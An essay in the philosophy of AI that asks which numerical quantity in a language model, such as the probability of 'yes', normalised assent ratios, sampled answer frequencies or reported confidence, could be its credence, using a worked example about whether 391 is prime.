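# Which Numerical Quantity in a Language Model Would Be Its Credence?

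## What is a credence, and which numbers in a language model could be one?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is sure that a train will be late has a credence at or near 1 that it will be late, someone who is sure that it will be on time has a credence near 0, and someone who is unsure has a credence in between.

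Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by computing probabilities, and researchers often treat one of these as the model's confidence in an answer. They can use the probability that the model answers "yes", a rescaled version of that probability, or the probability of a whole sentence. They can also ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, let the model reason first and average over the reasoning, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The results often differ, sometimes by a lot, so it is unclear which of them, if any, would be the model's credence.

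That question makes sense only if a model has credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judged this plausible but found the evidence inconclusive. They also argued that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, and that the standard measurements might all be wrong even if models do have credences. One can therefore assume that the credences exist and examine the measurements separately.

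### Degrees of belief

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences, but they express the same proposition because they mean the same thing (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Belief and desire are attitudes that people take to propositions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls credence the numerical counterpart of belief. For example, a person with credence .25 that it will rain today has a subjective probability of one in four for rain.

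It is less obvious what makes someone's credence .25 rather than .3. The traditional answer, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave in a 1926 essay, ties degrees of belief to the bets a person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple version of this link, on which a person whose credence in A is $a$ may acceptably pay up to $a$ × 100 dollars for a bet that pays 100 dollars if A is true. With a credence of .7, she may pay up to 70 dollars. The link is loose, though, because a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a cheap bet on something she is nearly sure of. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, notes that someone who refuses every bet on religious grounds may still have a high credence that people who bet go to hell.

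Most Bayesian epistemologists, the philosophers who study norms for credences, hold that a person's credences ought to fit together as probabilities do. Take a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. Then:

- no possibility has a credence below 0;
- the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1;
- the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

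Credences that satisfy these axioms are coherent. In particular, the credence in a proposition and the credence in its negation must add up to 1. In the usual argument for the axioms, we imagine someone who breaks this rule, with credence .75 in A and .30 in not-A. By the betting link, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. She has then paid $105 and will get back $100 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Some philosophers don't want to base a norm of belief on the risk of losing money, so they argue from accuracy instead. They point out that for any incoherent set of credences, there is another set that would be closer to the truth however things turn out.

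Arithmetic is a hard case for this picture. Because 391 = 17 × 23 in every possibility, "391 is prime" is true in none of them, and a fully coherent credence in it is 0. But people who have not factored 391 are unsure whether it is prime. For them, and presumably for language models, the axioms describe an ideal, but we can still ask whether their credences in "391 is prime" and "391 is not prime" sum to 1.

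Arithmetic also brings out a distinction that is easy to lose. Being 70% sure that 391 is prime is different from believing that there is a 70% chance that it is. Whether 391 is prime is not a matter of chance, so the belief about the chance would be false. But 70% is a sensible degree of confidence for somebody who has tried dividing 391 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and then given up. (Of the 24 numbers from 341 to 441 that none of those four divides, 17 are prime.)

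Williamson uses a lottery to separate credence from belief. Lottie knows that her ticket is one of 10,000 in a fair draw. She believes that its chance of losing is .9999 and bets accordingly, so by the betting standard her credence that it will lose is .9999. Out of caution, she forms no outright belief that it will lose. The ticket wins, but Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, because she fully believed a true proposition about the ticket's chance of losing, not the false proposition that it would lose. He reaches the same conclusion when he treats credences as real psychological states instead of betting dispositions.

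Ordinary language has the same split. On Williamson's account, "Probably she is in Spain" is a tentative statement about where she is, while "It is probable that she is in Spain" is a non-tentative statement about a probability. Language models produce both kinds of sentence. Asked whether 391 is prime, a model might output "Probably", which is a hedged answer about 391, or "There is a 70% chance that 391 is prime", which is an assertion about a probability. The probability with which the model produced that assertion is a further number, distinct from the 70%.

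### An inner state or a summary of choices

Philosophers and economists disagree about what a credence is. Mentalists take it to be a psychologically real state that, together with a person's desires, causes what the person does. Behaviourists take it to be a construct that a theorist derives from the person's choices. Their main support is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, one can represent that person as maximising expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On their view, the weights in that representation are the credences, and nothing further need exist in the head. Ramsey moved towards this view in *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), where he gave up the psychological reading of his earlier essay and recast subjective probability as a consistency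 condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Mentalists and behaviourists would test a number in a language model differently. For a mentalist, a credence is an inner state, and a candidate number can measure it wrongly. For a behaviourist, the credence is whatever number makes the best sense of the model's choices, so a probability inside the network counts as the credence only if it fits those choices. Keeling and Street think that AI researchers are committed to the mentalist reading. The researchers' evidence is mostly reports and answer counts, whereas a behaviourist would want consistent choices. The researchers also say they hope to learn how the model processes a question, which they could not get from a summary of its choices.

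That is probably right about much of the literature they discuss, but not about everyone. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, by the blogger Jessica, a speaker tries to present a study that infers a model's utility function from its decisions and reported beliefs. The audience objects to the word "beliefs", and then to each substitute the speaker offers, even "pseudo-probability vectors". Though the piece is satire, "belief" in decision theory really can mean just a probability distribution that helps to account for decisions, and someone who uses it in that sense makes no claim about an inner life.

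Interpretationism falls between the two readings. It holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best rationalising interpretation assigns it, where a rationalising interpretation is one that makes the system's behaviour sensible given what it believes and wants. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, formulate the view as the claim that a system, whether a person or a language model, has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

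They add that the view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist can therefore accept that a model has credences without deciding whether it is conscious or intelligent. But two interpretations that assign different credences could be equally good, and whether any theorem rules this out is a question about interpretationism in general.

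Interpretationists also differ over what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers traces the modern form of the project to two papers, by Donald Davidson in 1973 and David Lewis in 1974. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour alone, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about a person and must work out what that person believes, desires and means. Those facts are hard to get for a human, but anyone with access to a language model's files can read every number the network computes. Lewis's interpreter can therefore use the model's internal probabilities as evidence, whereas for Davidson's they matter only through their effect on the text the model produces.

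### How a language model produces its numbers

In an invented example, someone asks a model "Is 391 prime?" The correct answer is no. Before writing anything, the model has the following probabilities for the first token of its reply.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | .50 |
| "yes" | .04 |
| "No" | .30 |
| "Probably" | .06 |
| an irrelevant token | .10 |

A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and computes a probability for each. "Yes" and "yes" are separate tokens because they are different strings of characters. A real model would spread the last .10 over many thousands of tokens, but the example puts it all on one to keep the arithmetic short.

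The computation begins by turning each token of the question into a long list of numbers, which represents how that token tends to occur in text. A stack of processing layers then revises these lists again and again in the light of the other tokens in the question. From the result, a last step calculates one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. It can be any real number, positive or negative, and a higher logit means a more likely token. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $x_1, \dots, x_N$ into probabilities:

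$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can usually set. The ratio of token $j$'s probability to token $k$'s is $e^{(x_j - x_k)/T}$. The table is for $T = 1$, unit temperature, where the ratio of "Yes" to "No" is 5 to 3. At $T = 0.5$ the ratio is squared, giving 25 to 9, and at $T = 2$ it shrinks to about 1.3 to 1. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the top token, and as $T$ grows without limit, the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary become equal.

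These probabilities start out as predictions of text. In the first stage of training, the developer runs the network over a vast body of writing and adjusts it to give more probability to the token that comes next. Post-training then shapes the network into an assistant or a reasoner, using methods such as reinforcement learning. After that, the probability of "Yes" is no longer just an estimate of how often "Yes" follows such a question in the training text.

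For anything longer than one token the chain rule of probability applies. The probability of a text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ after a question $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Such products get small fast. Keeling and Street give the case of fifty words with a probability of .8 each, where the whole sequence comes out at about .000014. (This is why programs add up logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying.)

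To write text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input, runs the network again and picks the next. Plain sampling picks each token with a chance equal to its probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model in the example would answer "Yes" every time. Top-k sampling picks from only the $k$ most probable tokens, with chances proportional to their probabilities. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold $p$. In the example, top-k with $k = 2$ and top-p with $p = .75$ both leave only "Yes" and "No", so the model never answers "Probably". Top-p sampling with $p = 1$ is the same as plain sampling.

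Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning token by token, like any other text, and it becomes part of the input on which the answer's probabilities depend. The effect can be large for 391. To check whether 391 is prime, one has to try dividing it by every prime up to 19, since 20 squared is 400. Reasoning that stops at 13 finds no divisor and makes "Yes" very likely, whereas reasoning that goes on to 17 finds a factor and makes "No" nearly certain. The table above describes the model before it has written any reasoning.

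### The candidates

In the candidates below, $s$ is the question, $A$ is the set of affirmative tokens, $N$ is the set of negative tokens, and $r$ is a chain of reasoning.

| Candidate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | $P(\text{Yes} \mid s)$, or summed over synonyms, $P(A \mid s) = \sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s)$ |
| Normalised yes-probability | $\dfrac{P(A \mid s)}{P(A \mid s) + P(N \mid s)}$ |
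| Sequence probability of a sentence | $\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ |
| The same with length normalisation | $\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}$ |
| Answer frequency | $k/m$, for $k$ affirmative answers in $m$ samples |
| Marginal answer probability | $\sum_{r} P(r \mid s)\, P(A \mid s, r)$ |
| Reported confidence | the number the model writes when someone asks how likely the proposition is |

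Every probability in the table also depends on the temperature, so most rows stand for a family of numbers, one for each value of $T$. The rows are also not independent of each other. With plain sampling and one-token answers, for instance, the answer frequency converges on the next-token probability as the number of samples grows. For the proposition that 391 is prime, and with a few further stipulations about what the model writes, the candidates will give values from about .19 to about .76. Since 391 is not prime, the choice of candidate can determine whether the model counts as fairly confident of the truth or fairly confident of a falsehood.

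Reported confidence is text that states a number, while the other candidates are calculated from the model's probabilities or from counts of its answers. Keeling and Street doubt that reported confidence could be the credence itself. The model samples its report like any other text, so "75%" is one of several reports it might have given, each with its own probability. Keeling and Street also cite a worry from earlier research that a model could give well-calibrated numbers (ones that match how often it is right) merely by imitating a person who does.

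But the reports do carry information. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model that infers one hidden belief per case from many of a language model's responses. It then compared how well the reported probability alone and the inferred belief predicted the other responses. The reported probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best language models, but much less for weak ones. Because the inferred belief is itself derived from behaviour, the finding supports treating reported confidence as a credence more strongly on a behaviourist or interpretationist view than on a mentalist one. Still, it makes the reported probability a serious alternative to the probabilities inside the network.

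All the calculated candidates face a basic gap between the model's probabilities, which are over tokens, and credences, which are over propositions. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses separate symbols for the probability of the next token, the probability of a complete phrase, and the state of affairs that the phrases are about. The .50 in the example is the probability that "Yes" comes next, not the probability that 391 is prime, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a perfect predictor of human writing has factored 391 and found that it is not prime. If most people who answer the question in writing get it wrong, the predictor should still put a high probability on "Yes". Post-training presumably narrows this gap, since developers reward an assistant for correct answers, but that reward does not by itself turn the probability of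 a word into a degree of belief.

Researchers therefore need a rule for getting from next-token probabilities to credences, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that assigns strength of belief based simply on next-token probabilities. A rule for the 391 example must specify whether "yes" counts along with "Yes", how much belief "Probably" expresses, and how to treat the tenth of the probability that the model assigns to a token unrelated to the question.

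## Can the probability of "yes" stand for belief in a proposition?

The simplest rule for getting from tokens to propositions is to ask the model a yes-or-no question and take the probability of "yes" as its credence. Hofweber and colleagues build their account on this idea, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. A model minimally assents to a proposition $p$ if it gives "yes" a high enough probability as the next token after "Is it the case that $p$?". The rule applies to any proposition one can phrase as a question, and it uses only probabilities the model already computes. Keeling and Street discuss almost the same series of rules, which they call bridge principles, and reject them all.

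### From "yes" to a ratio

In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Hofweber and colleagues reach their definition in three steps. The first equates the model's credence in $p$, written $cr(p)$, with the probability of one word:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?)$$

For the proposition that 391 is prime, this gives .50. Keeling and Street call it the simple bridge principle. Both papers drop it because a model can also affirm $p$ with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and nothing makes "Yes" special.

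One could avoid the problem by telling the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", or by blocking all its other tokens. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because an instruction changes the text that the model has to continue, and blocking tokens changes the model. They leave both alone and add up the probabilities of all replies that amount to a yes. If $AS$ is the set of these assent sequences and $s$ is the question, the assent probability is

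$$as(p) = \sum_{a \in AS} P(a \mid s)$$

In the 391 example, "Yes" and "yes" have a combined probability of .54. Adding probabilities this way follows the additive bridge principle, except that Keeling and Street add the probabilities of single tokens, whereas the set $AS$ also contains longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more".

The sum is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies unrelated to whether $p$ is true. A model may decline to answer because it is an AI, or give a little probability to "triangle" or "Basingstoke". In the 391 example, an irrelevant token gets .10. If .54 were the credence that 391 is prime and the .30 for "No" were the credence that it is not, the two would add up to only .84, even if "Probably" and the irrelevant token expressed no belief.

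The third step is therefore to compare assent with dissent and ignore everything else. With $ds(p)$ for the total probability of dissenting replies, the final definition is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

For 391 this gives .54 / (.54 + .30), or about .643.

| What counts | Name in Keeling and Street | Credence that 391 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | simple principle | .50 |
| all affirmative replies | additive principle | .54 |
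| affirmative replies as a share of affirmative and negative ones | normalised principle | .643 |

Nobody can list every way of saying yes, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" as a practical approximation. Current experiments do something close to this. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), for example, adds up the probabilities of the first tokens of each answer word in upper and lower case, with and without a leading space, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no. The logarithm only changes the scale, so in the 391 example the odds of 1.8 to 1 become about .59, which can be converted back to .643.

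First tokens can mislead, though, because "No" also begins "No doubt about it". If .02 of the .30 for "No" came from that reply, it would count as assent under the full definition, and the credence would rise to .56 / .84, about .667.

Dividing also hides how much of the probability went to yes and no in the first place. A model that refuses to answer 99% of the time, and splits the remaining 1% between yes and no in the ratio 9 to 5, gets a credence of .643 as well. And since the division forces the two shares to sum to 1, their doing so is no sign of coherence. (The credence that 391 is not prime comes from a separate question. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow the two credences to clash, and would blame a clash on the model's rationality and not on their definition.)

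### Should "Probably" count?

The two papers agree up to this point, but they disagree about replies like "Probably", which has a probability of .06 in the example. Keeling and Street reject the normalised principle because of such replies. "Triangle" was ignored because it expresses no attitude to the proposition. But "probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express one, so by the same reasoning they should be counted.

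Keeling and Street see no obvious way to calculate a credence once answers like "probably" are included, because there are then two scales, the probability that the model gives to a word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses. For instance, it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedged replies out of the calculation of credence. They treat phrases such as "I am quite sure that $p$" and "it is doubtful" as reports on the speaker's own state. On their analysis, "I am quite sure that $p$" combines an assent to $p$ with a comment about the speaker, and only the assent should count. Their main reason is that hedges ought to match credences, so that a speaker should say "I am certain" only if their credence is very high. It is worth testing whether a model's hedges do match its credences,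 but the test would be pointless if the hedges had already been used to calculate those credences.

Keeling and Street have the better argument. The norm about matching also applies to plain answers, since people should not answer "yes" unless they are fairly confident. If that norm were a reason to exclude a reply, we would have to exclude "yes" too. "Probably" also does not divide neatly into an assent and a comment. Like Williamson's "Probably she is in Spain", the reply is a tentative statement, here about 391, and contains no flat assent.

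Leaving hedges out can even get the direction of belief wrong. Suppose a model, asked whether 391 is prime, gives "Probably" a probability of .90, "Yes" .02, "No" .06 and irrelevant tokens .02. Its credence by the final definition is .02 / .08, or .25, which implies that it thinks 391 is likely not prime. That would be a strange conclusion to draw about a model that answers "Probably" nine times out of ten.

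The division causes this problem because it amounts to assuming that, if the other replies were unavailable, their probability would be split between "yes" and "no" in the existing ratio. That assumption is tolerable for "triangle" but bad for "Probably", because someone who thinks 391 is probably prime and has to choose between yes and no will say yes.

Forcing a choice changes how often "yes" comes up. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a character in a story changes a belief. For stories with a cue meant to change the belief, the share of "yes" answers was 76.7% when the only options were "Yes" and "No", and 59.2% when there was a third option, that the information was insufficient. The normalised share would stay the same only if the third option reduced "yes" and "no" answers by the same fraction, about 23%.

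The problem of the two scales is less hopeless than Keeling and Street suggest. One can give "Probably" a value of, say, .7, count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and average these values by the probabilities of the replies:

$$\frac{.54 \times 1 + .06 \times .7 + .30 \times 0}{.90} \approx .647$$

In the 391 example, the exact value assigned to "Probably" hardly matters, since any value from .5 to 1 gives a credence between .633 and .667. For the model that nearly always replies "Probably", the same method gives about .66 instead of .25.

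But the average treats "Yes" as complete certainty, which it seldom expresses. It also gives .7 both to a model that always replies "Probably" and to one that replies "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" the rest of the time. A bridge principle was supposed to settle whether those two models believe the proposition to the same degree. So a complete rule has to count hedges, and whoever writes the rule has to choose a numerical value for each one.

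### Equivalent questions, different numbers

Keeling and Street's second objection would hold even if everyone agreed on how to count the replies. A model can give different probabilities of "yes" to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though both questions ask about the same proposition. A rule that relies on one of them chooses it arbitrarily. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make consistency across wordings a formal requirement by defining a credence for a whole class of questions with the same meaning. An estimate that varies within the class cannot represent that credence faithfully.

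Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much models' answers change when the options are "yes" and "no". Five models answered thousands of questions about legal texts, first with two named options and then in yes/no form. For example, they labeled a contract clause "Valid" or "Void", then answered yes or no to whether it was valid. In English, GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of 3,394 questions but said yes to only 37% of them. The other four models also shifted toward "no", and across the five the number of answers on the "no" side rose by 31% to 203%. Braun sampled at temperature 1, so these shares roughly estimate the average probability of each answer.

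Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. That is hard to square with the results for a further wording, "Do you disagree that...?", where rejecting the claim takes a "yes". All five models rejected the claim more often there as well, GPT-4o in 57% of cases against 37% with the named options. A tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains fits both results better. (The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.)

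Negation can make an even bigger difference. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short inferences, such as from "Savir must be at the party" to the conclusion that he will probably be there. Accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% across five positive wordings, including "Is it true that...?" and "Is it correct that...?". But Claude Opus 4.7 said yes 10.0% of the time when asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and 66.4% of the time when asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid".

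Hasan and colleagues point out, though, that "Is it not correct that...?" can be a request for agreement. Most English speakers would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Paris is in France?". If Opus 4.7 interpreted the questions that way, answering "yes" affirmed the conclusion, and part of the shift comes from treating two different questions as one.

Hasan and colleagues also found models that lean towards one answer whatever the question. The smallest Qwen3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid conclusions when asked in a positive form, but rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones. For such a model, a high probability of "yes" is weak evidence that it believes the proposition. Earlier researchers, whom they cite, estimated this kind of lean from an input without content and divided it out, which the Minimal Assent Connection does not do. If the model in the 391 example favoured "yes" by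 3 to 2 after a blank question, this correction would lower its odds from 1.8 to 1.2 and its credence from .643 to .545.

The order and labels of the options usually matter less. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of model-question pairs got the same answer in all 33 draws, even though the options were in reverse order in 12 of them. Changing which letter stood for which answer made no difference. The exception was gpt-5-mini, where reversing the order in a yes/no format shifted the answers by up to 23.3 percentage points.

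Sampling alone should cause some variation in a model's answers, but rewording the question adds more. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to two different wordings. Wording had a larger effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

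Paraphrasing does not always change the probabilities much. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, at least 93.8% of paraphrases changed the model's probabilities by no more than a margin fixed in advance, although the order of the evidence did affect them.

Stability can also be a bad sign, because a score that is stuck near 1 will barely change when a question is reworded. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 facts, each worded in two ways. Confidence, measured by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, changed by .163 on average between the wordings. They also had the model judge whether its own answer was true, and computed $P(\text{True}) / (P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}))$, which has the same form as the normalised yes-probability. This score changed by only .025, but it was nearly always close to an extreme, and on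 a separate set of factual questions it was close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike.

This doesn't prove that models lack credences, because people also give different answers to equivalent questions. Braun cites an estimate of around 10% for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, yet we don't infer that survey respondents have no degrees of belief. A person may also be more confident that 391 is prime than that no number from 2 to 390 divides it, because she hasn't noticed that these are the same claim. So when two wordings give different numbers, the measurement may be at fault, or the model's credence may depend on the wording. Either way, the answer to one wording cannot simply be the model's credence in the proposition.

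### Averaging over paraphrases

An obvious repair is to ask in many ways and take the mean. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, define a model's distribution of answers to a question, understood as a meaning, as the average over its $m$ wordings:

$$Q(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(t_i)$$

Here $Q(t_i)$ is the distribution of answers to the wording $t_i$. The test used 1,000 trivia questions and GPT-3.5, now an old model. With six samples from a single wording, the uncertainty score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79.0% of the time. Taking the six samples from six different wordings raised this to 84.9%, a real gain for predicting errors.

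Averaging over wordings works best against random noise. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of the probabilities that models report, treats each measured error as a stable part plus noise from the wording. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over three wordings reduces it to $\sigma^2/3$ but doesn't change the stable part. The same applies to the probability of "yes". If every yes/no wording biases a model towards rejection, as in Braun's English questions, averaging over more of them will not remove the bias.

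The formula also gives every wording the same weight, and Cox and colleagues simply assume that the wordings are equally likely. Suppose three wordings of the question about 391 give .643, .70 and .40. Their mean is .581. Adding a near-duplicate of the third wording, also with .40, lowers the mean to .536, though the model has not changed. One could instead weight wordings by how often people use them, but it is hard to see why a phrase's popularity should affect how strongly a model believes something. Keeling and Street mention a repair of this kind in a note and say that it would need its own theoretical motivation.

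The choice of weights is arbitrary, but its effect is limited because any weighted mean lies between the lowest and highest values. If ten reasonable wordings give numbers between .62 and .66, the weights hardly matter, and it is reasonable to speak of a credence of about .64. If the numbers run from .40 to .70, the average can depend heavily on the weights, and the range is more informative than any single number within it.

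### Predicting text and judging truth

A more basic objection is that a model, like the perfect predictor that has factored 391, may give "yes" a high probability only because people tend to write it. This objection would apply even if every wording gave the same number. Hofweber and colleagues make it more precise. They hold that different mental states have different standards of correctness. For example, a false belief that one is the head chef of a French restaurant is defective, but imagining the same thing is not defective just because it is false.

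If a model has only learned to predict text, the standard for its internal states is how well they help it do so, not whether they are true. Even if the model builds a picture of the world, a false picture that improves its predictions meets that standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models do not in general have beliefs.

They reply that further training can change the purpose of a model's internal states. When human raters reward a model for truthful answers, its states come to serve truth as well as prediction, and falsehood then counts as a defect in them. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera could have a similar effect, as could training it on a text that someone selected because it was true. A text that just happens to be true would not be enough, because the purpose of the selection matters. They concede that raters can reward only what they themselves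 believe to be true, but note that human perception raises a similar worry, since it may show us only how things appear.

This reply gives a reason to think that a trained assistant's "yes" is about 391 rather than about what people write, but it does not show that the size of the probability is a degree of belief. Suppose that a model's degree of confidence that 391 is prime is .7, and that it gets one point for each correct answer. If it says "yes" with probability $q$, its expected score, given that confidence, is $.7q + .3(1-q) = .3 + .4q$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, even though the model is only 70% confident.

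The same training that teaches a model to answer "yes" when a proposition is true may also make its answers depend more on wording. Cox and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2, which had only learned to predict text, with the chat version, which was further trained on human feedback. Spreading 12 samples per question over six wordings improved the base model's uncertainty scores from 87.5% to 88.1% and the chat model's from 79.2% to 83.6%. The chat model's larger improvement suggests that the further training made it more sensitive to wording, though this is only one old pair of models.

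Hofweber and colleagues' definition concerns "revealed" belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, and they say it will not work for a model that can lie, that is, assert what it does not believe. They doubt whether one can make sense of a model's beliefs apart from what it reveals. A behaviourist could accept this, but Hofweber and colleagues started from the view that beliefs are internal states with truth as their standard. Their doubt is hard to reconcile with that view, because an answer can misrepresent an internal state.

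A model's answers can differ from its beliefs even when it isn't lying. In its main set-up, *Written Once, Read Differently* instructs the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, and then computes the same ratio of "yes" to "no". A model that follows those instructions well will give "yes" a probability that matches the share of adults who would say yes, whatever the model itself believes.

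## Is temperature one the right scale, or should probabilities be rescaled?

The model's yes-probability for "391 is prime" is .643 at temperature 1. Rescaling to T = 2 lowers it to .573, and rescaling to T = 0.5 raises it to .764.

For a two-way answer, the effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". By the softmax formula, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits divided by T. If $p$ is the probability of "yes" at T = 1 and $p_T$ is its probability at temperature T, then

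$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of .9 means odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds shrink to 3 to 1, a probability of .75, and at T = 0.5 they grow to 81 to 1, a probability of about .988. A probability of .5 stays at .5 at every temperature.

Changing the temperature cannot turn a leaning towards "yes" into a leaning towards "no". If the log-odds of one proposition are twice those of another at one temperature, they are twice as large at every temperature. Temperature sets how much confidence a given gap between two logits represents. Without it, the logits show that one proposition has higher log-odds than another, but they don't give a probability for either.

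Keeling and Street raise a problem for inferring credences from a model's answers. If a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing the temperature affects the answers but not the weights, so it should not change the credences. Keeling and Street suggest solving this by privileging the temperature that the developer used in training, which is typically 1.

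### The argument from training

In next-token training, the penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave, at T = 1, to the token that actually came next. This penalty is called log loss. Suppose that 70% of the texts that reach a certain point continue with "yes" and the rest with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability $p$ has an expected penalty of

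$$L(p) = -.7\log p - .3\log(1-p)$$

The derivative, $-.7/p + .3/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = .7$, where the penalty is about .611. If the model gives .9 instead, the penalty rises to .765.

The same holds for any number of tokens. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the next token in the training text and $p$ the model's distribution. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) + \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

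The model cannot change the first part. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster gives the actual probability.

Training gives T = 1 a special status because it adjusts the probabilities at that temperature and no other. The value 1 is only a convention. If the developer had divided the logits by 2 throughout training, the model would have learned logits twice as large, and its probabilities would have matched the text at T = 2. Keeling and Street's version of the argument allows for this. They say the training temperature is a non-arbitrary choice because the probabilities at that temperature are the estimates the model reached by trial and error.

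But these are estimates about text. The perfect predictor of human writing that has factored 391 still gives "Yes" the higher probability if most writers would answer "Yes". This holds at every temperature, so no rescaling will recover what it has computed about 391. Keeling and Street also caution that, even at T = 1, we lack a positive reason to think that the distribution of a model's answers reveals its credences.

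The gap is narrower where the text is mostly true. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model that only predicts text can end up calibrated about facts, in the sense that its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Suppose a model gives its favoured answers a probability of 70% on a set of questions where they are right only 60% of the time. It could lower its log loss by giving those answers less probability. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and they conjecture that training makes such easy improvements. In their experiments, nearly all base models (those trained only on next-token prediction) were well calibrated at T = 1 when they answered without reasoning first.

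However, every prompt in these experiments contained five solved examples. After five correct answers, the most likely continuation is a sixth, so predicting the text is nearly the same as judging what is true. We can therefore infer little from the result about questions that people usually get wrong.

A model's probabilities also match text less well as it writes more. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared base models' log loss on human text with their entropy, which is their expected log loss on text they generate themselves. The two would be equal if the models' probabilities were right. Instead, the entropy per token rose above the log loss as the generated text grew longer, and on prose the larger models did hardly better than the smaller ones. Models are trained to continue human writing, but in use they have to continue their own,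 including its mistakes. The training argument is therefore strongest for a short answer straight after a question, which is also where the yes-probability comes from.

### The argument from additivity

A second argument for T = 1 is that rescaling can make credences incoherent, because the same proposition can get different credences depending on how we group the alternatives. Suppose Ann, Bea and Carl are the only people who could have written an anonymous pamphlet, and a model gives them probabilities of .5, .3 and .2. To rescale these to T = 0.5, we square each one and divide by the sum of the squares, which gives Ann .25/.38, or .658. But if we only want to know whether Ann wrote the pamphlet, we could first merge Bea and Carl into "someone else", with a probability of .5. Ann then stays at .5 after rescaling.

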